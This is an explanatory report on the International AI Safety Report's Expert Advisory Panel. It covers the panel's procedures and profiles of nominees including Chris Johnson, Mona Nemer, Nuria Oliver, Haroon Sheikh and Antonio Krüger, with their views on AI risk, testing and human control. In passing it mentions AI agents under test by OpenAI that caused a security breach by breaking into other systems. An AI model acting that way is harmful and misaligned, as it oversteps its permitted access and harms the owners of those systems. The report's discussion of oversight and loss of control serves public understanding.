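# European, Middle Eastern and Canadian nominees to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel

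## What the panel does and whom each government named

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. National governments nominate most of its members, and the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental body for economic policy) nominate one each.

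Fourteen of the panel's seats belong to the United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Ukraine, France, Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Because of the panel's working rules, a seat is poor evidence of what its holder believes about AI risk.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a common review of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, initially as the State of the Science Report. On 1 February 2024 Bengio and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a new name and a first panel of 32 nominees from 30 nations, the EU and the UN. In that announcement, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety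 Report*, ministers cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, as one inspiration for the guiding principles. The OECD had joined the panel by January 2025.

Three editions have followed. Seventy-five experts worked quickly to produce the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in May 2024, ahead of a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026 with more than 100. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the UK government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing it until they settle on a long-term international home (UK government,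 2025).

All three editions sort the risks under the same headings. "Malicious use" covers people using AI to do harm, which in the 2026 edition means crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. "Malfunctions" covers systems failing to operate as their developers or users intended, including loss of control. "Systemic risks" covers risks from the widespread use of AI, such as its effects on jobs.

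The topics under the headings have changed, though. In January 2025, the systemic group covered labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Bias had its own section under malfunctions. According to the summary in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, by the sustainable development think tank IISD, the 2026 systemic group covered only labour markets and human autonomy, and the malfunctions group only reliability and loss of control. The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. So a nominee who talks mostly about bias or privacy is discussing topics that had their own sections in 2025 but not in 2026.

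The EU's AI Act and the Report use "systemic risk" in nearly opposite senses, which can mislead anyone reading the European nominees' work. In the Act, the term means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the difference in its glossary.

### How a draft passes through the panel

Governments nominate the panel's members and can pick more or less whom they like. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, makes participation depend on nations' nominations and states no qualification for a seat. Bengio separately appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, so the nominating governments do not control who drafts the text.

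For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft. The writers considered nominees' comments alongside many others and decided which to accept. Bengio had kept the private sector out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, but he allowed company reviewers for the January 2025 version, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

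The panel has input near the beginning and end of the process. In the foreword to the interim version, Bengio thanked its members for shaping the scope and later giving feedback on the full draft. The rules call for at least two meetings, led by the Chair, during the making of each report. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits, but the Chair has the final decision on scope, writers and content, including wording.

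In a short November 2025 update to the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, wrote that the panel provides "technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The independent experts who write the Report, led by the Chair, have full discretion over its content. The 2024 and 2025 editions also carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work.

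When a nominee disagrees, the Chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides, and the secretariat shares a near-final version of the report with the panel. Members who still disagree may then have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, which is the only formal way to record dissent.

Panel members have used the dissent rule at least once. The Interim Report's "Differing views" section contains two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, then Ireland's nominee, on the tone of the text and gaps in its coverage. The contents page of the January 2025 edition lists no such section. This absence shows little, because a member who filed no note may have agreed with everything or may have lost an argument and let it go. The procedures were written only for the first report and its interim version, with a review due before any later report. However, the UK government's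 *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page that officials updated in July 2025 with the second edition in view, still presents the dissent rule as current.

Members also have a second job, which is in tension with the first. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of 4 July 2025, which lists the panel, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Seoighe described the role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. Because promoting the Report is part of the role, a nominee's praise for it in the press is weaker evidence than an unprompted remark would be.

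### The fourteen nominees

The British list of 4 July 2025 is the fullest one with job titles. The recommended citation of the February 2026 edition has a newer set of names, without job titles or countries, and no later change has been found. The table takes the names from the 2026 citation and most of the job titles from the July 2025 list. "First listed" means the earliest edition or list that includes the name. Nominees first listed in May 2024 may have served since the panel's launch that February.

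| Country | Nominee | Post | First listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Chris Johnson | Chief Scientific Adviser, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | January 2025 |
| Canada | Mona Nemer | Chief Science Advisor of Canada | May 2024 |
| Ireland | Aoife McLysaght | Government Science Advisor | February 2026 |
| Switzerland | Christian Busch | Deputy Head, Innovation, Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research | May 2024 |
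| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante (a research institute) | May 2024 |
| Germany | Antonio Krüger | CEO, German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | May 2024 |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Senior Research Fellow, Scientific Council for Government Policy | May 2024 |
| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for the Undersecretary of State for the Digital Transformation | May 2024 |
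| Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Chair, Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine | May 2024 |
| France | Jonathan Collas (probable) | Not established | February 2026 |
| Israel | Ziv Katzir | Head of the National Plan for Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, Israel Innovation Authority | May 2024 |
| Türkiye | Ahmet Halit Hatip | Director General of European Union and Foreign Relations, Ministry of Industry and Technology | May 2024 |
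| Saudi Arabia | Fahad Albalawi | Senior AI Advisor, Saudi Authority for Data and Artificial Intelligence | May 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | Noora AlMalek | Associate Project Manager, Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office | July 2025 |

Mexico's nominee to the panel is José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel, and the EU's is Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European AI Office.

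Ten of the fourteen nominees have held their seats since the first edition. The other four seats have each changed hands once. Angela McLean, the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, was the UK's first nominee, and Johnson had replaced her by January 2025. AlMalek replaced Marwan Alserkal of the Emirati Ministry of Cabinet Affairs between January and July 2025.

The Irish and French changes came after July 2025, when Seoighe and Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI, still held the seats. McLysaght can be matched to Ireland because the Irish government's *Minister O'Donovan welcomes the appointment of Government Science Advisor* gives McLysaght's post. Matching the other 2026 names to countries leaves Collas and Leandro Angelo Aguirre for the French and Philippine seats. Collas more likely holds the French seat, but this is an inference.

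Elsewhere on the panel, Kenya's seat went from Mary Kerema to Nusu Mwamanzi and back to Kerema, and the OECD's seat went from Jerry Sheehan to Audrey Plonk. The seats for Australia and the Philippines were empty in July 2025. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) confirms that Liming Zhu of the research agency CSIRO has since filled Australia's seat.

### The American absence

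The United States is the only country no longer on the list. Its first nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and by July 2025 its nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. The February 2026 edition has no American nominee, and Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating nations, down from 30 in earlier editions.

Bengio confirmed when the edition came out that the US had given feedback on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The reason is not publicly known, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have disliked the text, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements. The US also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that winter.

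The break probably came late, since Bengio and colleagues still described a panel from 30 countries in the November 2025 update. This is only weak evidence, because the British list also referred to 30 nations when two of the seats were empty.

### A different panel at the United Nations

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, so "Bengio's panel" can mean either body. The General Assembly created the UN panel by resolution on 26 August 2025. It then appointed 40 people for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

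Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are responsible for the content of its publications, while the Report's panel comments on a text that others write. The UN panel's members serve in their personal capacities, not as government representatives, according to the disclaimer in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). They affirm only broad agreement with the content and do not have to endorse every point.

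None of the fourteen nominees sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so its findings are no guide to what any of them thinks. The panel's roster, *Panel Members*, includes other nationals of nine of the fourteen countries, such as Sonia Livingstone for the United Kingdom and Román Orús for Spain. The only person on both panels is India's Balaraman Ravindran.

### What counts as a nominee's own view

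A personal statement is something the nominee said, wrote or signed under their own name. An institutional statement is a document of the nominee's employer or government. An AI strategy published by Türkiye's industry ministry, for example, would not show whether Hatip agrees with it. The distinction is less clear for people whose job is to speak for an office. A foreword signed by a chief science adviser is a personal statement, but it may also reflect the office's position. Affiliations also change. Monti appeared under the University of Chieti-Pescara in May 2024 and as a legal expert for a member of the Italian government by January 2025.

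The citation for the Report's 2026 edition lists the panel members among its 92 authors, so a search for Krüger's or Oliver's publications may well turn up this long document on cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel members contributed technical feedback, so the Report does not count as a personal statement by any of them.

"Loss of control" also needs care, because some definitions are stricter than others. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel's definition is broader and covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel used it in a September 2026 brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on a security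 breach by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The broader definition is more useful for understanding the nominees' views, since a person can worry about a system that nobody can reliably stop without believing that the loss of control would be permanent.

Each profile takes up the same four questions:

1. Which risks does the person name?
2. What, if anything, does the person say about loss of control?
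3. What remedy does the person favour?
4. Has the person promoted the Report or commented on it in public?

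## Science advisers and research officials: the United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland and Switzerland

Chris Johnson, the British nominee, is a software engineer who has worked mostly on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. He headed computing science at the University of Glasgow from 2014 to 2020 and then ran science and engineering at Queen's University Belfast. In July 2024 he became the first Chief Scientific Adviser at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of his statements about AI risk predate that job and draw on his engineering work.

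### Chris Johnson and systems that cannot stop

Chris Johnson's research concentrates on systems where halting to look for malware would itself create a hazard, according to the British government's biography, *Professor Chris Johnson*. Air traffic controllers, for example, have to keep aircraft apart even when part of their network is infected, so their centre can't safely take it offline to examine it, as an office could with a server.

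The University of Glasgow, in *Shaping Policy, Legislation and Regulation in European Air Traffic Management*, credits Johnson with extending Boolean logic driven Markov processes to cyberattacks. This technique combines a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident with a model of how each component moves between working and failed states. Johnson used it to estimate the probability that an attack would succeed while routine faults were also occurring. He also set up cyber security laboratories for Britain's civil nuclear industry and, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Chris Johnson FREng FRSE*, co-wrote UN guidance on cyber security for nuclear facilities.

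His earlier research was about learning from accidents. In the loss of two NASA missions, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2, he found many mismatches between the software requirements and engineers' assumptions about the environment. He also had teams of investigators from different agencies apply different modelling techniques to the same scenarios, to see whether the technique or the person was biasing the recommendations. When European air traffic officials reviewed their safety plan, they used his diagrams of the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen, which involved a software reorganisation at the Zurich control centre.

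The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London called Johnson as an expert on why firefighters had such trouble reaching their commanders by radio. Apps and Cuffe, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 52*, reported his evidence of October 2021. The radios in the firefighters' breathing apparatus transmitted at only one watt to avoid igniting anything, and a weak signal is less likely to get through walls. Crews also carried more powerful handheld radios, but Johnson had seen no evidence that anyone had assessed the risks of using them, or that the fire brigade had tested its equipment sufficiently for a high-rise fire. He blamed "a culture of making do" for delays in replacing old equipment.

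He recommended that fire services adopt safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. He also wanted the brigade to consider training, policy and procurement together instead of focusing on the specifications of each device. These recommendations were not about AI, but he applies the same principle to machine learning, where he wants evidence that a system will work in the conditions it will face before people depend on it.

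### Why learned software is hard to assess

For more than forty years, safety engineers have ranked hazards by likelihood and severity, and have spent limited money accordingly. Standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and DO-178, for aircraft software, extended this approach to computers. Johnson (2018), in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, argued that AI in autonomous systems makes both hard to reason about, because a control system has to rely on old training data when it responds to a new situation. He wrote in the abstract that the paper "struggles to retain the foundations of risk assessment". The paper dates from January 2018, years before chatbots were in wide use, and is about control software.

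The paper's subtitle refers to "non-determinism", a term that can mislead, because a trained network with fixed settings can give the same output every time for the same input. But no engineer wrote the rule the network follows, so nobody can read the rule and work out what it will do with an input unlike its training data.

In a simplified air traffic example with invented numbers, two aircraft are on course to collide. They will do so only if the control centre's alert software and the controller both miss the conflict and the aircraft's own warning systems fail. If these three failures are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance of a collision is 1 in 100 million per conflict.

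Suppose a learned version that does equally well on recorded traffic replaces the alert software. About 3,000 test conflicts without a miss would support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for traffic like the recordings. A volcanic ash cloud might then close half the airspace and squeeze flights onto unfamiliar routes. If the software now misses 1 conflict in 10, the chance of a collision rises a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Nobody could have known beforehand whether the software would miss 1 conflict in 10, 1 in 2 or still 1 in 1,000. A controller who has come to rely on the alerts may also miss more conflicts when the software does. The failures would then not be independent, and multiplying the three numbers would give the wrong answer.

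Conventional software can also fail in strange traffic, but engineers can inspect its rules to see which cases they cover. This matters because testing alone can't provide the very high confidence such systems need.

Johnson discussed retraining in the Living With AI Podcast's *AI and Defence* (2024), which he recorded that April, three months before he joined DSIT. He said people often choose machine learning because they can retrain it when the world changes. But each retraining can alter the system's behaviour in unintended ways, so engineers have to rebuild their confidence in it each time. They can run test cases, but he saw a "catch 22" in this, because machine learning is attractive in uncertain environments, where unintended consequences very often come from something nobody anticipated and therefore nobody tested. His example was driverless cars, which had trained over millions of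 miles and could still be unprepared for pedestrians who broke the traffic rules.

He proposed rigorous testing, intensive monitoring after deployment and, where the software controls something physical, either human control or interlocks, which block dangerous actions whatever the software commands.

Safety engineers are still debating how to test AI systems. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes the verification of machine-learning components in safety-critical applications as an open question, even though the standards bodies ISO and IEC had just published guidance on it. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), by Chambers at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, examines how to adapt traditional risk assessment for autonomous systems in industry.

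It is less clear how much of this carries over to general-purpose AI, the Report's subject. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that much of it does. They criticise current assessments of general-purpose systems for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter, and they propose a framework based on the methods of high-reliability industries. Applying those methods is harder for general-purpose AI. Engineers can list the ways alert software might fail because it has one job, but nobody has a comparable list for a system that writes code, gives medical advice and carries out tasks online. Interlocks also suit a drone better than a chatbot, and Johnson proposed them only for machine learning that is connected to a physical system.

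He has said little about language models in particular. While he was DSIT's adviser, he warned in an interview with DAFNI, a research data platform, that training on data produced by earlier models, including their hallucinations, was already harming these models. He concluded that people would need to track where data came from and whether somebody had collected it or a machine had inferred it.

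### Weapons and human control

In 2022 Johnson was working with the defence company Thales, for the Ministry of Defence, on practical ways to ensure that machine learning is used ethically in weapons systems, according to the Royal Irish Academy's *Chris Johnson*. On the Living With AI Podcast he defended such research, arguing that other countries are developing these systems and that if Britain abstains, its teenage soldiers may have to face them. He supported the ethical limits that the British and American militaries had adopted, partly because the checks they require also make the systems more reliable.

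Johnson went further on proportionality, the rule that force should be in proportion to the military effect. He suggested that machine learning developed with ethical principles in mind might be more proportionate than a human. That could be true, but showing it would require the kind of evidence about unfamiliar situations that his 2018 paper found so hard to get. He seemed aware of this gap, saying that somebody has to provide technology that demonstrates compliance with principles like proportionality, and that he hoped academic research would do it.

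He also came closest here to discussing loss of control. He said some weapons under development "stretch the human ability to control them" to the very limit, and mentioned high-energy weapons that can engage several targets faster than a person could. He noted that soldiers often cannot control a conventional weapon either once they have fired it. He said it "remains to be seen" whether Britain could keep its restrictions against less scrupulous adversaries.

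So Johnson worries about people being unable to direct or stop a machine in time. He is concerned about speed and about governments choosing to give up control under military pressure. He did not discuss AI systems that pursue their own goals or resist correction. No public statement by him on losing control of general-purpose AI, or on the Report, was found.

### The end of DSIT

In office, Johnson remained interested in failures that contingency plans don't anticipate. In January, at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's session *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025), he said he was proudest of his work on the recovery from CrowdStrike, the outage caused by a faulty security software update the previous summer. The outage looked like a cyberattack at first. He explained that if contingency plans are too narrow,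 the cyber team can say that the problem isn't theirs. He also told the MPs that he was "slightly uncomfortable" with official guidance describing advisers like him as licensed dissidents. He valued disagreement but wanted it to be collegiate.

Eighteen months later his department, DSIT, was abolished by the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet of 22 July 2026, explained how its work was divided. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce joined the prime minister's office.

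Johnson appears to have moved to BIST. The University of Leeds' *Ensuring science delivers for future generations*, an account of his visit there, describes him as the new department's Chief Scientific Adviser, although it gives the last word of the department's name as "Technology" instead of "Trade". His GOV.UK biography still has his old title.

If Johnson, Britain's nominee, did move, he now advises a department that does not run AI policy, and he no longer shares a department with the Report's secretariat, which is part of the AI Security Institute. His panel seat doesn't depend on his department, but he would be further from the officials who work on AI risk every day.

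Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services, whereas the AI minister now answers to two departments, neither of which runs those services. The government argued that AI adoption is urgent and needs a push from the centre of government. Dunlop was sceptical because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change how departments work when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

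### Angela McLean on the missing path to catastrophe

In November 2023 Angela McLean, Johnson's predecessor on the panel, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps from existing models to a catastrophe, whereas she could explain how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic. Johnson had complained in 2018 that engineers couldn't put a probability on the accident, but McLean's concern was that they couldn't yet describe it. She was more relaxed than he was about technology that nobody fully understands, noting that many medicines work for unknown reasons while other checks keep them safe enough. But she said AI did not yet have an equivalent of the test-tube trials used for new drugs.

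### Mona Nemer and public trust

Mona Nemer is a cardiovascular researcher who was vice-president of research at the University of Ottawa for 11 years. She has been Canada's Chief Science Advisor since 2017. The job is to give the government independent scientific advice, and she is careful to tell politicians that she does not make policy.

In October 2025 she addressed a meeting of science and technology ministers in Kyoto. Her speech, *Science, Technology and Innovation for Future Society* (2025), was about trust in AI, which she said governments should not treat as "an afterthought". Because AI systems cross borders, she wanted standards that work together across countries, transparent evaluation methods, and ways to share lessons quickly when something goes wrong. She named bias and misuse as risks that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was addressing. She closed with what "Canada believes",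 so the speech is partly a government position.

Her model was biotechnology, which she argued countries began overseeing decades ago and which gave them life-saving medicines in return, including the mRNA vaccines against covid. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think regulation must hold a technology back, but it is a weaker guide to what the regulation should contain. A vaccine stays the same after a regulator approves it, while a developer can retrain an AI system the following month, as Johnson worried. Sharing lessons quickly, as Nemer proposed, would help with that, but only after a problem has appeared.

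She described the problems more specifically in a 2026 interview with McGill Health e-News, around the time of a lecture at McGill University. She said AI tools can reproduce or amplify biases, produce inaccurate outputs and obscure how they reached a conclusion. She advised young scientists to use the tools critically, learn about data and AI methods whatever their discipline, and keep human judgment in their work. These problems threaten the reliability of research, and individual scientists can do something about them.

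Nemer has also appeared twice before a parliamentary committee on science since the autumn of 2025. Members recalled discussing a law on major national projects and whether she had met the prime minister at the November 2025 session. *Science Advice* (2026), her prepared remarks for the second session on 8 June 2026, mentioned AI only as the reason for her office's new data governance framework and research integrity policy.

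Nemer said much more in answer to questions, according to *Evidence* (2026) from Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research. The government had published an AI strategy the week before, and Nemer said the minister had consulted her on it. One member described protests in Hamilton, Ontario, by people who wanted no AI at all. Nemer found such distrust "quite preoccupying" because, in her view, countries that had rejected earlier technologies had become less prosperous as a result, at least in the sector concerned. She wanted more education about AI and faster adoption, because she thought people who use the technology will come to trust it or learn to use it in a trustworthy way. She also wanted clear guardrails and a policy framework to reassure the public about "bad actors", again citing biotechnology.

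It is doubtful that using a tool leads to trust in it. People can get comfortable with a tool without being able to tell when it is wrong, especially if it obscures how it reaches its conclusions, as Nemer warned in the McGill interview. Education would help, but it is different from adoption.

She was firmer on transparency and sovereignty. She thought it "absolutely essential" for people to know when the government has used AI to manage their file, because secrecy could cause a backlash and set adoption back. She argued that data centres on Canadian soil are not enough, and that Canada would remain vulnerable, particularly over health data, unless it also developed and ran the algorithms itself.

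She did not mention loss of control or the Report in Kyoto, at McGill or before the committee in June. The closest she came to discussing loss of control was insisting that scientists use human judgment to check results. Nobody on the committee asked her about the subject, and they spent much of the session on research cuts and university hiring, so her silence is weak evidence of what she thinks. Her remarks suggest that she fears a public rejection of AI at least as much as what AI might do.

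### Ireland and Switzerland

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's former nominee, filed two dissenting notes to the interim version of the Report, and these are the best evidence of his own opinion. Their complaint about tone concerns how the Report presented the risks and doesn't show that he thought any of them unreal. Seoighe works for Research Ireland, the state research funding agency, but its decisions about which AI research to fund don't show the rest of his views.

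No talk, interview or panel appearance has turned up in which Christian Busch, the Swiss innovation official, gives a personal view of AI risk.

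## Researchers and scholars: Spain, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Ukraine

Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, is a computer scientist who writes mostly about the harm AI already does. She trained as a telecommunications engineer in Madrid and earned a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Barcelona Metròpolis, the city of Barcelona's magazine. She has directed research at the telecoms companies Telefónica and Vodafone, and now runs ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit foundation she co-founded to study responsible AI.

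### Nuria Oliver on present harms

Oliver calls her approach human-centred AI. She wants systems that add to people's abilities without replacing them and leave people free to make their own decisions. *Inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales* (Oliver, 2025), her November essay for the Spanish magazine *Telos*, describes how existing systems fall short of these aims.

Her main example was discrimination. A hiring system learns from records of past decisions. If employers rejected women more often than men, a system that imitates those records well will do the same, and Oliver thinks it will often make the bias worse. She argued that automated discrimination can be more dangerous than human discrimination because it operates at scale and appears objective. A single model can screen applicants for thousands of employers.

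She also fears that people who let AI decide too much will lose skills they no longer practise, such as critical thinking, reading comprehension and writing. The Report's 2026 edition has some evidence for this. According to the summary in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and worse at detecting tumours. But detecting tumours is a narrow, measurable skill, and Oliver also lists empathy and creativity, for which such evidence would be much harder to get. She doesn't seem to think the loss is inevitable, since she has co-written a paper on using a Socratic chatbot to strengthen students' critical thinking.

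Her case on manipulation is weaker. She wrote that developers can now model people's desires and personalities well enough to influence their decisions without their noticing, and that elections in the United States and Britain had clearly shown this. But she did not estimate how many voters changed their minds, and a campaign can target voters precisely without persuading them.

The Report's 2026 edition has a narrower focus that leaves out her concern with bias but still includes the loss of skills, under the topic of human autonomy.

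Her remedy is a set of requirements with the English acronym FATEN:

- F is for fairness, meaning guarantees against discrimination and stereotyping.
- A is for autonomy, accountability and the augmentation of human intelligence.
- T is for trust and transparency, which includes telling people when they are dealing with a machine.
- E is for education, beneficence and equity.
- N is for non-maleficence, which covers prudence, security, reliability, reproducibility and privacy.

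Oliver wants regulation and independent audits to back these up, and she would teach computational thinking from the first year of primary school. On equity, she complains that a few American and Chinese companies hold most of the data on human behaviour. She wants new ways to own and govern data, but admits that ownership is hard to define for something people can copy endlessly at almost no cost.

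The requirements can also conflict. For example, to check a hiring system for racial bias, an auditor usually needs to know the applicants' race, which a strict privacy rule might keep secret. FATEN doesn't rank them, so someone has to decide which requirement matters more in each case.

### Oliver on intelligence and determinism

Oliver wrote in *Telos* that AI is certainly not more intelligent than humans. She accepted that a system may beat the best human at chess or translation, but said each system can do only its own task. She also listed qualities that current systems lack, including common sense, a model of the world, emotions, consciousness and the ability to keep learning.

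This describes a chess program well but not general-purpose AI, because a single general-purpose model can translate, write code and classify images. Some of the missing qualities also matter little for safety. The agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 caused a security breach, and whether they had emotions or consciousness made no difference to the people whose systems were at risk.

Dengel, a managing director at the German research centre DFKI, agrees with some points on Oliver's list but thinks more highly of AI. In a 2026 opinion piece, *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, he wrote that AI lacks continuous learning and a robust understanding of the world. He thought that AI able to build ever better AI on its own was still far off, but allowed that in many respects AI already is more intelligent than humans, or soon will be.

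Oliver has said less about catastrophe. In *Intelligence for all*, an interview from 2021 or later, the magazine Talento a bordo asked her whether technology could get out of hand, as in the *Terminator* films. She quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst, and said she had spent 25 years trying to make it the best. When asked about AI's drawbacks, she named bias, loss of privacy, unequal access to data and manipulation.

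So she accepts that AI could go very badly, but she did not explain how. Her *Telos* essay describes a gradual, voluntary loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another because it is convenient. It doesn't discuss systems that people cannot stop.

The English version of the *Talento a bordo* interview ends with her saying that all technological growth entails progress. This is probably a translation error. She had just said that people must guide technology in humanity's favour, and in *Telos* she wrote that not all technological development is progress.

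Oliver also wants the public to have more influence over AI. The Chilean newspaper La Tercera reported in *Deberíamos tener una voz sobre qué tipo de Homo sapiens queremos* that she wants citizens to mobilise against what she calls "false technological determinism", the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. She said very few people feel able to use technology to solve their own problems or change society.

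Her opposition to determinism is in some tension with her claim, in *Talento a bordo*, that humanity needs AI "to survive as a species" because of problems such as climate change and ageing populations. If humanity does need AI, people can choose only which kinds to build and where to use them. That may be all the choice she has in mind. In *Telos* she asked whether anyone really needs an intelligent assistant to turn on the lights, and preferred simpler tools wherever they work better.

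### Haroon Sheikh and the lessons of electricity

Haroon Sheikh, the Dutch nominee, also thinks society can influence the course of AI, a view he bases on the history of earlier technologies. He works at the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government. In *Mission AI*, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers call AI a "system technology", a rare type that affects society as a whole. The earlier system technologies they cite include electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The book began as one of the council's advisory reports, so it represents the council's position as well as Sheikh's.

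When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. If AI is similar, most of its effects will depend on what people build around it, so nobody can predict them by studying the model alone.

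*Mission AI* sets society five tasks. The history of the car gives a rough idea of what each involves.

| Task | What it means for AI | A parallel from the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demystification | Clarifying what AI is | Separating real dangers, such as collisions, from imagined ones |
| Contextualisation | Creating a working ecosystem around it | Paved roads, petrol stations and mechanics |
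| Engagement | Involving diverse groups | Listening to pedestrians as well as drivers and carmakers |
| Regulation | Developing frameworks that direct its use | Driving licences, speed limits and seat-belt laws |
| Positioning | Engaging internationally | Treaties on road traffic |

For frontier AI risks, this approach favours building up institutions over relying on one decisive rule. Its advantage is that competent inspectors and well-trained staff are useful whichever harm occurs. The approach also suits some kinds of misuse. For example, the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack depends heavily on how well hospitals and power companies have protected their computers.

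But people made cars safer largely by learning from accidents. Governments began requiring seat belts only after decades of road deaths, and societies could survive learning that slowly because no single crash endangered a whole country. This way of learning would fail if the first serious AI accident were too large to recover from. AI is also changing faster than electricity did, with new models every few months. An ordinary car needs a driver, but an AI agent chooses many of its own steps, and the history of engines offers little help with software that breaks into other people's systems during a test.

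The framework leaves room for such risks, since the regulation task could include safety tests before release. However, the comparison with earlier technologies gives policymakers little reason to look for dangers those technologies did not have. In *Five tasks for embedding AI in society* (2023), an animation about the book, the WRR said demystification involves dispelling "unrealistic doomsday scenarios" as well as excessive expectations. The council does not rule out realistic scenarios there, but it treats fear of catastrophe mainly as a misunderstanding to clear up.

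The council's English material dates from January 2023, before AI agents were widely used, and the original advisory report is even older. Both are therefore poor evidence of what Sheikh thinks about the agents of 2026.

### Antonio Krüger and an airbag for AI

Antonio Krüger, the German nominee, heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit public-private partnership, and has been a professor of computer science at Saarland University since 2009. He studies how people interact with machines. When the Report's 2026 edition came out, he also compared AI with cars, saying in DFKI's press release that there was still no "airbag for AI", meaning a reliable mechanism that protects people before major damage occurs.

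Engineers can design a car's airbag because they know what a crash is like. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration and triggers the bag within a fraction of a second. For general-purpose AI, designers would first have to decide what the sensor should detect, and they would face Johnson's problem of failures that nobody anticipated.

Krüger expects research on trustworthy AI to help. In *Making Germany AI-proof in the years to come* (December 2023), he described this as work to make systems reliable, safe, robust, fair, inclusive and transparent. One method he favours is combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic methods, which store knowledge as explicit facts and rules. He recommended it again in *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*, a DFKI press release from January 2025.

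In a hospital, for example, a neural network might read a doctor's notes and suggest a drug and a dose. A second program would compare the suggestion with a list of maximum doses and known drug interactions. It would block an overdose even if the network was highly confident, and an inspector could read the rule it had applied.

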